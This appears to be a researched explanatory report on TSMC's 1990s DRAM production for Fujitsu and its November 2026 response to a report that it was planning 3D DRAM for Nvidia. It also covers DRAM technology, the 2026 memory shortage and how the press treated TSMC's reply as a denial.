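# TSMC's past DRAM manufacturing and its November 2026 denial of memory plans

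## What are DRAM, 3D DRAM and a chip foundry?

On 6 November 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, had begun planning production of a new kind of memory chip, 3D DRAM, at the request of its biggest customer, the AI chip designer Nvidia. TSMC responded that it is a dedicated foundry serving the logic chip industry, according to *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*, published by Tom's Hardware the next day. On 9 November, 서 (2026) wrote in *엔비디아가 부른 TSMC 'D램 개발'…삼성·SK '메모리 3강' 흔드나*, published by the Korean news agency Newspim, that TSMC had mass-produced ordinary DRAM about thirty years earlier.

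How far these statements conflict depends on what kind of chip DRAM is, and on what a foundry does.

### The DRAM cell

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers. Phones, laptops and servers use it to hold running programs and their data. It loses its contents when the power goes off. "Random access" means the processor can go straight to any location without reading through the others first.

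DRAM stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor holds a tiny electric charge to represent a 1 and is empty to represent a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a wire that many cells share. To write a bit, the chip turns the switch on and charges or drains the capacitor. To read a bit, it turns the switch on and lets the charge flow onto the wire, where an amplifier detects the very small change in voltage. This destroys the stored value, so the amplifier has to restore it immediately.

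The charge also leaks away when the cell isn't being read or written, so the chip reads and rewrites each row of cells every few tens of milliseconds while the power is on. Engineers call this refresh, and it is why DRAM is called "dynamic".

DRAM's advantage is its density. 快科技's *台积电BEOL内存杀到！0.017平方微米单元面积硬刚3D DRAM* (2026) compares it with SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, which needs six transistors for every bit. SRAM doesn't need refreshing, but it takes up so much silicon that computers include only a little of it. A 16-gigabit DRAM chip, a common size in PC memory, has about 17 billion cells.

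### Why standard DRAM is a commodity

An industry body called JEDEC publishes a standard for each generation of DRAM, such as DDR4 or DDR5. The standard fixes the voltages, timings, commands and electrical connections, so a DDR5 module with Samsung chips will work in the same slot as one with Micron chips. Because buyers can switch suppliers, they choose mainly on price, which makes standard DRAM a commodity.

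Logic chips, which perform computations, are less interchangeable than DRAM. An Nvidia processor can't be swapped for a rival's on the same board, because its design and much of the software that runs on it are specific to Nvidia.

Jeongku Choi, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint, argues that AI has turned memory from a commodity into a scarce, high-value resource, and that buyers now care more about securing supply than about negotiating on price (quoted in 박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). This is a fair description of bargaining power in late 2026, but DDR5 chips are as interchangeable as they were before the shortage. If supply catches up, buyers can go back to playing one maker off against another.

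### 3D DRAM and HBM

In ordinary DRAM, the cells lie side by side in a single layer on the surface of the silicon. For decades, manufacturers fitted more bits onto a chip by shrinking the cells. 3D DRAM would instead stack cells in layers within one chip. The purpose is higher density, according to TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026). Makers of flash memory, which stores files in phones and solid-state drives and keeps them without power, started stacking cells in the 2010s, but 3D DRAM is still under development.

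High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, also stacks memory vertically, but at a later stage of manufacture. The memory maker first finishes ordinary flat DRAM chips, then thins them, stacks them, often twelve or more to a stack, and connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an AI processor in the same package. The short distance allows a very wide connection. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for a DDR5 module.

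The base die is the chip at the bottom of the stack that handles the traffic between the memory and the processor. It is mostly logic, so a logic foundry can make it. *La fame di memoria di Nvidia potrebbe cambiare anche TSMC* (Notarianni, 2026) reports that Nvidia has asked the three big memory makers to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for the base die of NVHBM, a custom HBM for Nvidia's accelerators.

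News reports often confuse 3D DRAM with HBM. 張 (2026), in *台積電將進軍先進記憶體戰場？*, correctly describes 3D DRAM as vertically stacked cells, but then adds that it shortens delays and is a perfect match for AI chips' need for extreme bandwidth. Stacking the cells puts more bits on a chip, but does not by itself shorten delays or increase bandwidth. Bandwidth depends on how many connections run to the processor and how fast each one is, which is the problem HBM addresses. A company could combine the two technologies by building a future HBM stack from 3D DRAM chips.

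TSMC could make base dies, or mount finished HBM stacks next to processors, without manufacturing any DRAM cells, but to make 3D DRAM it would have to manufacture the cells.

### What a foundry is

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are integrated memory manufacturers, which means they design their DRAM, make it in their own fabs (factories that build chips on silicon wafers) and sell it under their own names. They therefore keep the gains when prices rise sharply, but can be left with unsold stock when prices collapse.

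A foundry manufactures chips that its customers design. The customer owns the design, pays the foundry for the finished wafers, and sells the chips at whatever price it can get. Morris Chang founded TSMC on this model in 1987, and it allowed companies without fabs, such as Nvidia, to enter the chip business. TSMC is a pure-play foundry, meaning it sells no chips of its own, so customers don't have to hand their designs to a competitor. Samsung, by contrast, sells its own memory and also runs a foundry that makes logic chips for others.

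"Foundry" refers to who owns a chip's design and "logic" to the kind of chip, though people in the industry often use the words interchangeably because most of the foundry business is in logic. Intel has made logic chips of its own design for decades without being a foundry for them. A foundry can also make memory, provided the memory is another company's product.

PSMC, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker, already makes DRAM for customers as well as selling it under its own name. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from its own consumer DRAM rose 74.2% on the previous quarter, to $200 million, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Including its DRAM foundry business, the rise was 47%, so foundry revenue must have grown more slowly. That is roughly what one would expect when prices are soaring, because the company that owns the chip collects the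 higher price first.

So calling TSMC a foundry does not by itself rule out DRAM, though saying that it "serves the logic industry" comes much closer. In a case like the one The Information described, it would matter whose design the fab was making and who would sell the chips.

### The memory market in late 2026

The world spent more than $192.6 billion on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate of the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. Evertiq gives its figures for these suppliers:

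| Company | Home | DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | $72.8 billion | +19.4% |
| SK hynix | South Korea | $55.3 billion | +43.4% |
| Micron | United States | $39.8 billion | +10.4% |
| Nanya | Taiwan | $4.2 billion | +59.9% |
| Winbond | Taiwan | $1.5 billion | +48.9% |
| PSMC (own DRAM only) | Taiwan | $0.2 billion | +74.2% |

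The first three took about 87% of the total. The next largest was CXMT, a Chinese company, with 9% by Counterpoint's count, up from 5% a year earlier. The small Taiwanese firms make older types of DRAM and are growing fast because the big three are leaving that market for more advanced products.

Almost all of the boom comes from higher prices rather than more memory sold. Counterpoint put third-quarter revenue 369% above the year before, with only about 4% more bits shipped. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, about four and a half times the price a year earlier if both figures cover the same twelve months. One basic PC chip set a price record nineteen months in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

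The construction of AI data centres is behind the shortage. In August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash together would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and 68% in 2027. Notarianni explains that the three leading makers are moving investment and wafers towards memory for servers and AI, where they earn more, which leaves less capacity for the memory in PCs and phones.

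HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of the DRAM market fell because revenue from standard DDR memory grew by 500%. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) gives Counterpoint's explanation for the DDR growth. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, make heavy use of general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as AI accelerators. AI data centres used to have four accelerators for each CPU and now have about two, and the CPUs use conventional DRAM. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, cabinets of linked processors sold to data centres, the DRAM attached to each CPU socket has nearly tripled, to 1.5 terabytes.

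Nvidia needs both kinds of memory and buys mostly from three companies. It can't sell an accelerator without its memory, so a shortfall at any of the three can delay complete systems. The Information's article, quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, described Nvidia and Apple as looking for additional supply. Apple had already raised the prices of its devices because of memory costs. A fourth large supplier would help Nvidia even if its chips were no cheaper, because Nvidia would have another source of memory.

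### Were prices already levelling off?

Several headlines in November 2026 suggested that the price rises were ending, which may have been true for flash. On 5 November, Han (2026) reported in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers thought flash prices could rise no further (NAND is the usual type of flash). By 24 November, Amir (2026), in *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*, saw a decline coming in flash prices but not yet in DRAM prices.

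For DRAM, what had begun to flatten was the forecast. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* sets out the estimates that TrendForce presented in Seoul on 18 November for general-purpose DRAM:

- a rise of 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026
- 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027
- 3–8% in the second
- 0–5% in each of the last two

Compounded, the 2027 figures would leave prices between 8% and 31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint was a little more cautious and expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Both firms expected prices to settle at several times their 2025 level.

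TrendForce lowered its 2027 outlook on 25 November. Two days later, it forecast that if server shipments grow more slowly, continued growth in supply would cause contract prices for every type of DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports both forecasts. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit retailed for about $675 in the United States at the end of November, and its price was still rising, according to Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026).

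On 1 December Evertiq repeated TrendForce's forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the current quarter, and gave a figure of 15–20% for all DRAM, including HBM. TrendForce expected slower increases because long-term contracts with price ceilings now cover nearly half of all purchases, and makers of PCs and phones are close to the most they can pay.

The shortage was therefore real when The Information published its story, and memory prices were still rising a month later. It is much less certain that the shortage will last long enough to matter to a newcomer. Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory fabs to start production only in 2028, the year TrendForce expects prices to fall. If TSMC had only begun planning a plant in November 2026, it could hardly open before those fabs, and the shortage might well be over by then.

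## What was reported in November 2026, and what did TSMC reply?

### The report of 6 November

The Information published Liu's *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending* on a Friday. Citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, Liu wrote that the company "is considering expanding into the advanced memory chip manufacturing sector". In a second paragraph, which Parekh reproduces, Liu added that TSMC had "recently started drawing up plans" for 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request.

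The Information reported only that TSMC was working out how it might enter the memory business. A large company can work out what a factory would cost and then drop the idea, normally without outsiders hearing of it. On 8 November, *三星、SK海力士壓力大 韓媒：台積電進軍記憶體恐整碗端走AI晶片供應業務* (張, 2026) drew on coverage in the Seoul Economic Daily, a South Korean business newspaper, and added that TSMC had not yet decided whether to invest, how much to spend or when to begin production.

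張's article from the day before gives most of the other details. K.C. Hsu (徐國晉), a vice president who once ran Micron's operations in Taiwan, led the project. He now oversees TSMC's advanced packaging, the work of mounting several chips close together in one unit. TSMC could build a new fab or buy and convert an existing one. Parekh notes that Micron took the second route earlier in 2026, when it bought a fab site from PSMC for $1.8 billion. A purchase would save TSMC the time needed to construct a building with clean rooms, but TSMC would still have to install DRAM equipment and develop a process for a chip that no company yet makes in volume.

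It was unclear when production might start. 快科技 gives a date of 2029, with targets of about three times the bandwidth of HBM5E, a future generation of HBM, and energy use below one picojoule per bit. It names no source for the date or the targets. Bandwidth and energy per bit are also odd targets for a technology meant to fit more cells on a chip. They would suit a new way of connecting memory to a processor much better, so 快科技 may have mixed up two different projects.

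Other news organisations, including Bloomberg, picked up the story within hours. Reuters asked both companies for comment, but neither had answered when 張 wrote on the morning of 7 November, Taipei time. That afternoon 吳 (2026), in *傳台積電布局3D DRAM 專家：應會以共同開發或驗證為主*, reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency that an economist expected joint development or technical trials at first, and no rush into mass production. Like 張, 吳 credited The Information's two anonymous sources for the plan itself and had no separate source, so the wider coverage that weekend still rested on those two people.

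The report included details that TSMC could easily have corrected if they were wrong, such as the name of the vice president in charge. This makes the report somewhat more credible.

Parekh writes that TSMC's shares rose on the news. Newtalk, the Taiwanese site that carries 張's articles, reported that the US-listed shares gained 6.33% that day. But the main US index of chip stocks gained 4.21% in the same session, and TSMC had lost 10.78% the session before, during a general sell-off. Much of the rise was probably a rebound that would have happened without the memory news.

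### TSMC's reply

TSMC replied on Saturday 7 November, when a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company "focuses on our core business at all times". The spokesperson identified that business as "dedicated IC foundry" (an IC, or integrated circuit, is a chip) and said TSMC's mission "for years to come" is to be a trusted provider of technology and manufacturing capacity to the "global logic IC industry".

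The Commercial Times, a Taiwanese financial daily, had a slightly different version of TSMC's reply. 이 (2026), in *TSMC '메모리 반도체 사업 진출설' 공식 부인…“기존 파운드리 집중”*, a report for South Korea's Electronic Times, summarises it as a statement that TSMC does not comment on market rumours or speculation and concentrates on its foundry business. 이 calls this position 원론적, a Korean word for an answer that keeps to general principles and avoids the particular case. Parekh also describes a two-part reply, in which TSMC refused to comment on rumours and then stated its mission.

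TSMC's refusal to comment on the rumour neither confirmed nor denied it. If TSMC gave both newspapers the same answer, it offered the sentences about its foundry business in place of a comment.

### The wording of the statement

The first sentence is about emphasis. TSMC may have business outside its core, and it can focus on its foundry while a vice president studies something else. "Dedicated", which means the same as "pure-play", is stronger. It would be hard to reconcile with TSMC selling memory under its own name, but not with TSMC making a memory chip that Nvidia owns, since DRAM chips are ICs too.

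The word "logic" in the second sentence bears most on memory. The natural reading is that a company that exists to serve the logic industry does not make DRAM. Read very literally, though, the phrase describes whom TSMC supplies, and Nvidia is one of the largest logic companies. If TSMC made 3D DRAM for Nvidia to use with its processors, it would still be providing technology and capacity to a logic chip company.

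The spokesperson probably did not intend anything so subtle, because the sentence repeats, almost word for word, a mission that TSMC has printed in its annual reports for years. The older text also includes "for years to come", the only part of the reply about the future. TSMC did not have 3D DRAM in mind when it adopted that phrase, so reading it as a promise about the technology would be a mistake.

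Set against the report, the reply leaves a good deal untouched. The Information had made these claims:

- Nvidia asked TSMC to make 3D DRAM.
- TSMC had started to draw up plans.
- Hsu was leading the work.
- TSMC was weighing a new fab against the purchase of an old one.

In the sentences that Tom's Hardware and 이 quote, TSMC's spokesperson did not dispute the reported details, mention Nvidia or 3D DRAM, or deny that a study exists.

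TSMC does not normally discuss individual customers' business, so it would have avoided naming Nvidia whether the report was right or wrong. But it could have said that it had no plans to make DRAM without revealing anything about a customer.

### The case for reading it as a denial

Tom's Hardware asked TSMC about memory, and a spokesperson replied by reciting the company's mission statement, which mentions logic. Tom's Hardware took this as a denial. On this view, the choice to give that reply to a question about memory matters more than the statement's literal content. Similarly, if a reporter asks a restaurant owner about rumours of a hotel and the owner replies "we run restaurants", most listeners will conclude that there is no hotel.

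The phrase "at all times" also supports this reading. It would be a strange choice for a company preparing to announce a move into memory, because customers and shareholders could later quote it back. Companies often say only "no comment" when a report is accurate and they are not ready to confirm it. TSMC went further and described a business that, as ordinarily understood, does not include DRAM.

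This is a good argument against the version of the story in which TSMC becomes a fourth large memory company, competing with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron under its own name. It is a much weaker argument against what The Information reported. Even if Hsu did have a small team drawing up options for Nvidia, TSMC would still have been a dedicated foundry on 7 November, with logic as its core business, and its spokesperson could truthfully have given the same answer. The reply is therefore very little evidence about whether such a team exists.

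### How "focuses on foundry" became "denies"

The change began in the Tom's Hardware article, the first to carry the statement. It paraphrased TSMC as calling itself a "pure-play logic foundry" that "plans to remain a logic foundry", and commented that this "essentially means a denial of the report". The paraphrase combines "foundry" from the first sentence of the statement with "logic" from the second, which makes a firmer claim than TSMC made in either. The word "essentially" shows that the denial is the reporter's inference. The headline, "TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request", omits that qualification, and a later sentence beginning "Despite the denial" also treats the inference as fact.

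The Korean translation made the denial sound a little firmer still. 이 added the word "official" to "denial" in the headline, although the body of the article says only that TSMC had put forward a position. The Korean text also says TSMC is concentrating on its "existing" foundry business, a word missing from the English statement, and explains "logic" in brackets as "non-memory". That is the usual Korean gloss, but it makes TSMC describe itself as a supplier to the non-memory chip industry, which sounds much more like an answer to a question about DRAM than the English does.

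快科技 says that TSMC publicly denied developing 3D DRAM for Nvidia, but TSMC did not make that denial. 快科技 then argues that the denial covers only a large-scale entry into DRAM in the short term and leaves long-term research open. TSMC may well think along those lines, but it did not distinguish between the short and the long term.

On Monday 9 November, *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia* (Hsiao, 2026) covered the reply in Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Meanwhile, *美매체 “TSMC, D램 제조 사업 진출 검토”* (김, 2026), in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, and the Spanish-language *TSMC estudia fabricar chips de memoria avanzada DRAM 3D impulsado por Nvidia* (Europa Press, 2026) reported the original claim to general readers.

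| Date in November | Source | Headline | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Tom's Hardware | TSMC "denies" | "essentially means a denial" |
| 8 | 이 | TSMC "officially denies" (Korean) | TSMC states a position |
| 8 | Parekh | TSMC "eyes memory" | "Not a denial" |
| 9 | Hsiao | TSMC "reaffirms foundry focus" | TSMC "has pushed back" |
| 9 | TechNode | TSMC "reaffirms logic foundry focus" | TSMC "remains focused" on logic |
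| 9 | 快科技 | "official denial" (Chinese) | a denial for the short term only |
| 9 | 김 | TSMC is reviewing DRAM (Korean) | TSMC is reviewing a move into memory |
| 9 | Europa Press | TSMC is studying 3D DRAM (Spanish) | TSMC is weighing a move into memory |

Newspim's report belongs with the last two. On the afternoon of 9 November, 서 still described TSMC as reviewing 3D DRAM production, called this a new variable in the global memory market, and mentioned the company's past DRAM business.

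Of these versions, "reaffirms" is the most accurate because it describes what TSMC did without adding an inference. Hsiao's "pushed back" is also fair, since it conveys that TSMC was unhappy with the story without claiming that TSMC contradicted any of it. Parekh's "Not a denial" is right about TSMC's wording but could suggest to readers that the report is true, which the wording doesn't support either.

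### The Intel denials of 2025

TSMC had denied reports about Intel outright the year before. On 3 April 2025 The Information reported that Intel and TSMC had tentatively agreed to form a joint venture to run Intel's factories, in which TSMC would take a 20% stake. Two weeks later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the company's quarterly earnings call that TSMC was not discussing a joint venture, or licensing or transferring its technology, with any other company. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had approached TSMC about an investment or a partnership. TSMC said within days that it was not in such talks with anyone.

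Both denials directly addressed the newspapers' reports of talks. TSMC said there were none with any company, so it didn't need to single out Intel. It could have done the same in November 2026. A sentence such as "we have no plans to manufacture DRAM" would have answered the story without mentioning Nvidia.

Companies have a legal reason to choose carefully between these two kinds of answer. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a manufacturer that had denied three times that it was in merger talks while the talks were going on. The court held that such a false denial can break securities law if the talks would have mattered to a reasonable investor. It also noted that "no comment" generally counts as silence. TSMC's shares trade in New York, so the same law applies to what it tells the American market. A listed company takes hardly any risk by restating its mission,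 whether or not a report is true, but an outright denial is risky if the report is true, so investors can give a denial some weight.

The comparison is weak evidence that TSMC avoided a denial in 2026 because it could not truthfully make one. A chief executive will know whether the company is in talks with another company, but what counts as an internal study is less clear. TSMC has thousands of engineers and works on memory technology for use inside logic chips, so it might have been hard to justify a flat statement that nobody there was looking at 3D DRAM, even if The Information's story was wrong.

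The Intel stories could also do TSMC more harm. Many shareholders did not want it to spend money rescuing a rival, and a joint venture could have put its manufacturing technology at risk. Judging by the share price, the memory story worried shareholders much less, and a company has little reason to formally deny a rumour that does it no harm.

The Information's record on TSMC is not a reason to treat its report as settled either. Intel's new investors in 2025 were the US government, the Japanese group SoftBank and Nvidia, not TSMC. The sources for the April story may have described a real negotiation that later collapsed. A plan for 3D DRAM at the stage Liu described could also collapse, even if the report about it was accurate.

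Wei's denial took two weeks and came at a scheduled event, while the 2026 statement came from a spokesperson on a Saturday, a day after the story broke. Speed does not explain the difference in wording, because TSMC's answer to the September 2025 report was also quick but was explicit. TSMC usually holds its fourth-quarter earnings call in mid-January, when analysts will be able to ask its chief executive about DRAM directly, as they could about Intel.

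## Did TSMC mass-produce DRAM about thirty years ago?

TSMC's announcements from the 1990s support 서's statement that the company once mass-produced ordinary DRAM. In January 1997, TSMC said a new fab was about to start volume production of 16-megabit DRAM, then a standard memory chip for PCs. The chips were for customers, but TSMC named only one, the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu. How many chips TSMC made, and when it stopped, is much harder to establish.

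### The contract with Fujitsu

On 14 June 1996, TSMC (1996) announced an agreement with Fujitsu to make DRAM. Fujitsu would provide information and help for TSMC to develop a 0.35-micron (350-nanometre) DRAM process. In return, TSMC would reserve capacity on that process, which Fujitsu could use for 16-megabit or 64-megabit chips. Production would run from 1997 through 2000 in TSMC's new fab for 8-inch wafers, and the companies could agree to extend it.

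A 16-megabit chip stores two megabytes, about a thousandth of what a 16-gigabit chip holds. A typical home computer of 1997 had 16 or 32 megabytes of memory, so it needed eight or sixteen of these chips.

Kazunari Shirai, who ran Fujitsu's electronic devices group, said the deal would let Fujitsu "supply more DRAM products" to its own customers in early 1997. Donald Brooks, TSMC's president, expected the work to help TSMC offer advanced manufacturing to many customers in the near future. TSMC did not name any other company that wanted DRAM, either then or when production began.

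Fujitsu signed the contract in the middle of a price collapse. By late August 1996 a 16-megabit chip cost less than 1,000 yen (about $9), a fifth of its price in January, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. The big makers needed 1,200 to 1,400 yen to break even. Fujitsu brought forward mass production of 64-megabit chips at its Iwate plant in northern Japan by six months. Fujitsu (1997) confirmed in its annual report that it had shifted production from 16-megabit to 64-megabit chips.

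Fujitsu also reported that demand for 16-megabit chips had risen sharply, even though low prices had reduced its overall memory sales. Although the chip was selling at a loss, Fujitsu may have wanted TSMC to supply those customers while its own plants moved to the next generation. This is a guess from the timing, since neither company explained the contract that way.

### Volume production at Fab IV

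On 29 January 1997, TSMC (1997) announced that Fab IV, its second 8-inch fab, would begin volume production in February. The fab had completed a pilot run of 16-megabit DRAM and would make both that chip and various logic products for customers. Each wafer had room for 440 DRAM chips, including any faulty ones.

서's word for "mass-produced", 양산, is the usual Korean equivalent of "volume production". In the chip industry, both terms mean that a fab has finished its trial runs and is making a product for sale. Neither implies a particular quantity or a large market share, so "mass-produced" fairly describes what TSMC announced.

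TSMC could still have made DRAM in large numbers. It expected Fab IV to reach 22,000 wafers a month by the end of 1997. If a tenth of those had been DRAM wafers, they would have held about 970,000 chips a month, enough for 60,000 to 120,000 home computers if every chip worked. TSMC did not announce how it would divide the fab between DRAM and logic, so the tenth is only an illustration.

The DRAM process was also quite different from what TSMC used for logic. It had four layers of polysilicon, a conductive form of silicon, and two layers of metal. DRAM makers use the extra polysilicon to build the capacitor in each cell, whereas logic chips need more metal to wire their irregular circuits together. James writes in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*, which draws on chips that engineers have taken apart, that by 1994 TSMC had a logic process with three metal layers. It also had a process for mixed-signal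 chips, which combine digital and analogue circuits, with two layers each of polysilicon and metal. So TSMC could not have made the 16-megabit chip with its ordinary logic process. It needed a separate process, which Fujitsu was helping it develop.

Despite the article's title, none of the chips James shows is a DRAM. They include programmable logic from Altera and a graphics processor from Philips. This is hardly evidence that TSMC didn't produce DRAM, since James was tracing the development of its logic technology. A memory chip that TSMC made for Fujitsu would presumably have carried Fujitsu's name, which may be one reason few people now remember that TSMC made DRAM.

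A more serious weakness is that TSMC issued its announcement a few days before volume production was due to start. Two later sources suggest that production went ahead. *TSMC SETS SIGHTS ON #1* (Diefendorff, 2000) reproduces TSMC's own table of its fabs, which gives February 1997 as the start date for Fab 4 (TSMC's newer way of writing the name). According to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*, a company history from about 2002, TSMC was increasing production for Fujitsu by mid-1997 under their 1996 deal.

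Neither source gives a count of DRAM chips, and the contract allowed Fujitsu to order "more advanced products" instead. But TSMC had finished its pilot run of 16-megabit DRAM only months earlier, so the new production for Fujitsu was very likely DRAM.

### The founding charter

TSMC's charter did not allow it to sell its own DRAM. *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (McLellan, 2018) quotes a speech that Jim Dykes, TSMC's first chief executive, gave to the investment bank Montgomery Securities in January 1988. Dykes said that under TSMC's unique charter, "we can have no designs or products of our own". When TSMC asked customers what mattered to them, they most often said that a foundry should be a partner and not a competitor.

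The rule was still in force when TSMC was making DRAM. TSMC's *Company Profile*, part of its annual report for 1997, says the charter "prevents us from designing or making our own brand-name IC products". This wording is slightly narrower than Dykes's, but both versions are about who owns the product, and neither excludes making memory for other companies.

Fujitsu's contract worked that way. Shirai spoke of supplying Fujitsu's customers. In the Fab IV announcement, TSMC said that fitting 440 chips on a wafer would give its own customers wider profit margins "in the highly competitive DRAM market", where those customers, rather than TSMC, were competing.

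The word "commodity" therefore describes the chip better than TSMC's business. Fujitsu's 16-megabit DRAM was interchangeable with Samsung's or NEC's, but TSMC had a contract with one buyer, which had helped develop the process and reserved capacity for several years. TSMC manufactured DRAM, but it was not a DRAM supplier like Samsung.

The contract may not have protected TSMC from the fall in DRAM prices. The companies did not disclose the wafer price or whether it would change with memory prices. Foundries suffered from the slump in any case. TSMC's average price per wafer fell 22.4% in 1997, according to its *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd. Announces Fourth Quarter and 12-month Results* (1998).

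### Memory chips before the Fujitsu contract

TSMC had been making memory for several years before 1996, most of it apparently SRAM. The history *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd* says TSMC made 80% of Taiwan's SRAM in 1992. It says the company also made DRAM and EPROM, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power.

That history needs to be read with some caution. It dates TSMC's listing on the New York Stock Exchange to April 1996 and the start of construction at Fab IV to November 1995, while TSMC gave October 1997 for the listing and April 1995 for the groundbreaking. It cites no source for the 80%. It also gives no market share, customer, fab or chip capacity for DRAM, so it supports only the statement that TSMC was making some DRAM by 1992. Whether that was a steady business or a few small orders is unknown.

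In June 1996, Shirai said that Fujitsu was satisfied with TSMC's quality in their existing partnership "in logic and memory production". This is some evidence that TSMC had already made memory, but he did not specify the kind, and it could have been SRAM.

The evidence that TSMC mass-produced SRAM is much firmer. In the 1990s, PC makers bought SRAM as separate chips and placed them near the processor as a cache, a small store for data the processor is likely to need again soon. On 19 June 1996, five days after the Fujitsu announcement, TSMC (1996) reported that a 1-megabit SRAM for this purpose had gone into mass production. A new cell design took up nearly 60% less area than the previous one, so about twice as many chips could fit on a wafer. TSMC said this would help its customers stay profitable in an increasingly competitive SRAM market, and it made much the same argument for its DRAM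 seven months later.

TSMC also had a use for memory technology in logic chips. John Chen, its head of research and development, said the new SRAM process would help logic customers who wanted blocks of SRAM inside their own chips. TSMC also called its DRAM process a strong basis for embedded memory. It could therefore learn something useful for its logic business even from a memory contract with modest sales.

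In September 1996, TSMC (1996) said its manufacturing processes focused on "advanced logic, mixed signal and a wide array of memory processes". The phrase the spokesperson used in November 2026, "global logic IC industry", would have described the company poorly in 1996.

### Memory's share of sales

TSMC's results for 1997 list memory among the chips it could make, but do not break down sales by type of chip. *OPERATIONAL HIGHLIGHTS*, from TSMC's annual report for 1998, does not either. It attributes about 90% of revenue to wafer manufacturing and names the kinds of products the chips went into, such as computers and communication systems. A memory chip and a logic chip in the same PC would both count as computer chips on that list. If TSMC did publish a split between memory and logic, a likely place is Form 20-F, the annual report that foreign companies with shares listed in New York file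 with the US regulator.

The forecast for Fab IV gives a rough upper limit on the Fujitsu DRAM's share of TSMC's 1997 sales. TSMC expected the fab to bring in NT$4 billion that year and reported total sales of NT$43.9 billion. If Fab IV had met its forecast exactly and made only DRAM, that DRAM would have been about 9% of sales. The fab also made logic, which lowers the estimate, but demand recovered in the second half of the year, so the fab may have earned more than TSMC had predicted in January.

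DRAM seems most likely to have made up a few per cent of TSMC's sales in 1997, though this estimate depends on a guess about how much of the fab Fujitsu used. There isn't enough information to make a similar estimate for SRAM, which TSMC had been making for longer and may have sold in larger amounts, so the 9% limit on DRAM can't be applied to memory as a whole.

### DRAM from other companies' fabs

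Other companies made DRAM that can easily be mistaken for TSMC's. Vanguard, a Taiwanese chipmaker in which TSMC held 27% at the end of 1997, had its own DRAM business, which it later planned to leave in mid-2004, according to CENS's *Vanguard Int'l to withdraw from DRAM market in mid-2004*. In 2000, TSMC also took over two other Taiwanese chipmakers: Acer's chip subsidiary, formerly the DRAM maker TI-Acer, and the foundry WSMC.

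TSMC built Fab IV itself and started it in February 1997, more than two years before it first invested in Acer's subsidiary, so Fab IV was not the Acer plant. The table that Diefendorff reproduces lists the Acer and WSMC plants as Fabs 7 and 8, and Vanguard as an affiliate. The distinction is less clear after 1999. Acer's subsidiary had also been making chips for Fujitsu, so a reference to Fujitsu chips from a TSMC fab in 2000 could mean either plant.

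### When did production end?

The agreement with Fujitsu was due to run through 2000, but the last direct report of production under it is from mid-1997. Fujitsu began to withdraw from the commodity DRAM market in 1998, which would have removed much of its reason to buy DRAM from TSMC. The contract allowed a move to 64-megabit chips, but there is no report that TSMC made any.

TSMC's *Important Contracts*, another part of the annual report for 1997, does not mention Fujitsu by name, but it lists agreements with more than ten unnamed companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. TSMC guaranteed each of these customers a set amount of capacity for a number of years between 1995 and 2001. Fujitsu's reserved capacity fits that description well, so the omission of its name is weak evidence that the deal had lapsed.

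TSMC's later descriptions of itself don't settle the date either. In its annual report for 1998, TSMC still offered processes for "volatile" memory, and it used the term again in a press release in 2000. Volatile memory loses its contents without power, and includes SRAM as well as DRAM. The 2000 release was about an 8-megabit SRAM that TSMC was making for Etron, a Taiwanese chip designer. TSMC was therefore still making separate memory chips for customers in 2000, whether or not it was still making DRAM.

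TSMC was evidently still willing to include DRAM in its plans for new fabs. RF Globalnet (1999) reported in December that Fab 12, which TSMC was about to build, would make logic, memory and chipsets. TSMC and Vanguard were planning neighbouring fabs and had considered supporting each other in logic and DRAM production, though Vanguard would presumably have supplied most of the DRAM expertise.

By June 2000, DRAM was an optional addition to TSMC's main technology. Diefendorff described a range of logic processes to which customers could add modules, including one for embedded DRAM. TSMC (1999) had introduced that module on its 0.25-micron process in November 1999. Diefendorff did not mention stand-alone DRAM chips, but an article about new logic processes could easily have left out a contract in an older fab. Some production for Fujitsu may therefore have continued until the agreement expired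 at the end of 2000. More likely, the work had already stopped between 1998 and the middle of 2000.

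## What became of the DRAM makers that TSMC partly owned?

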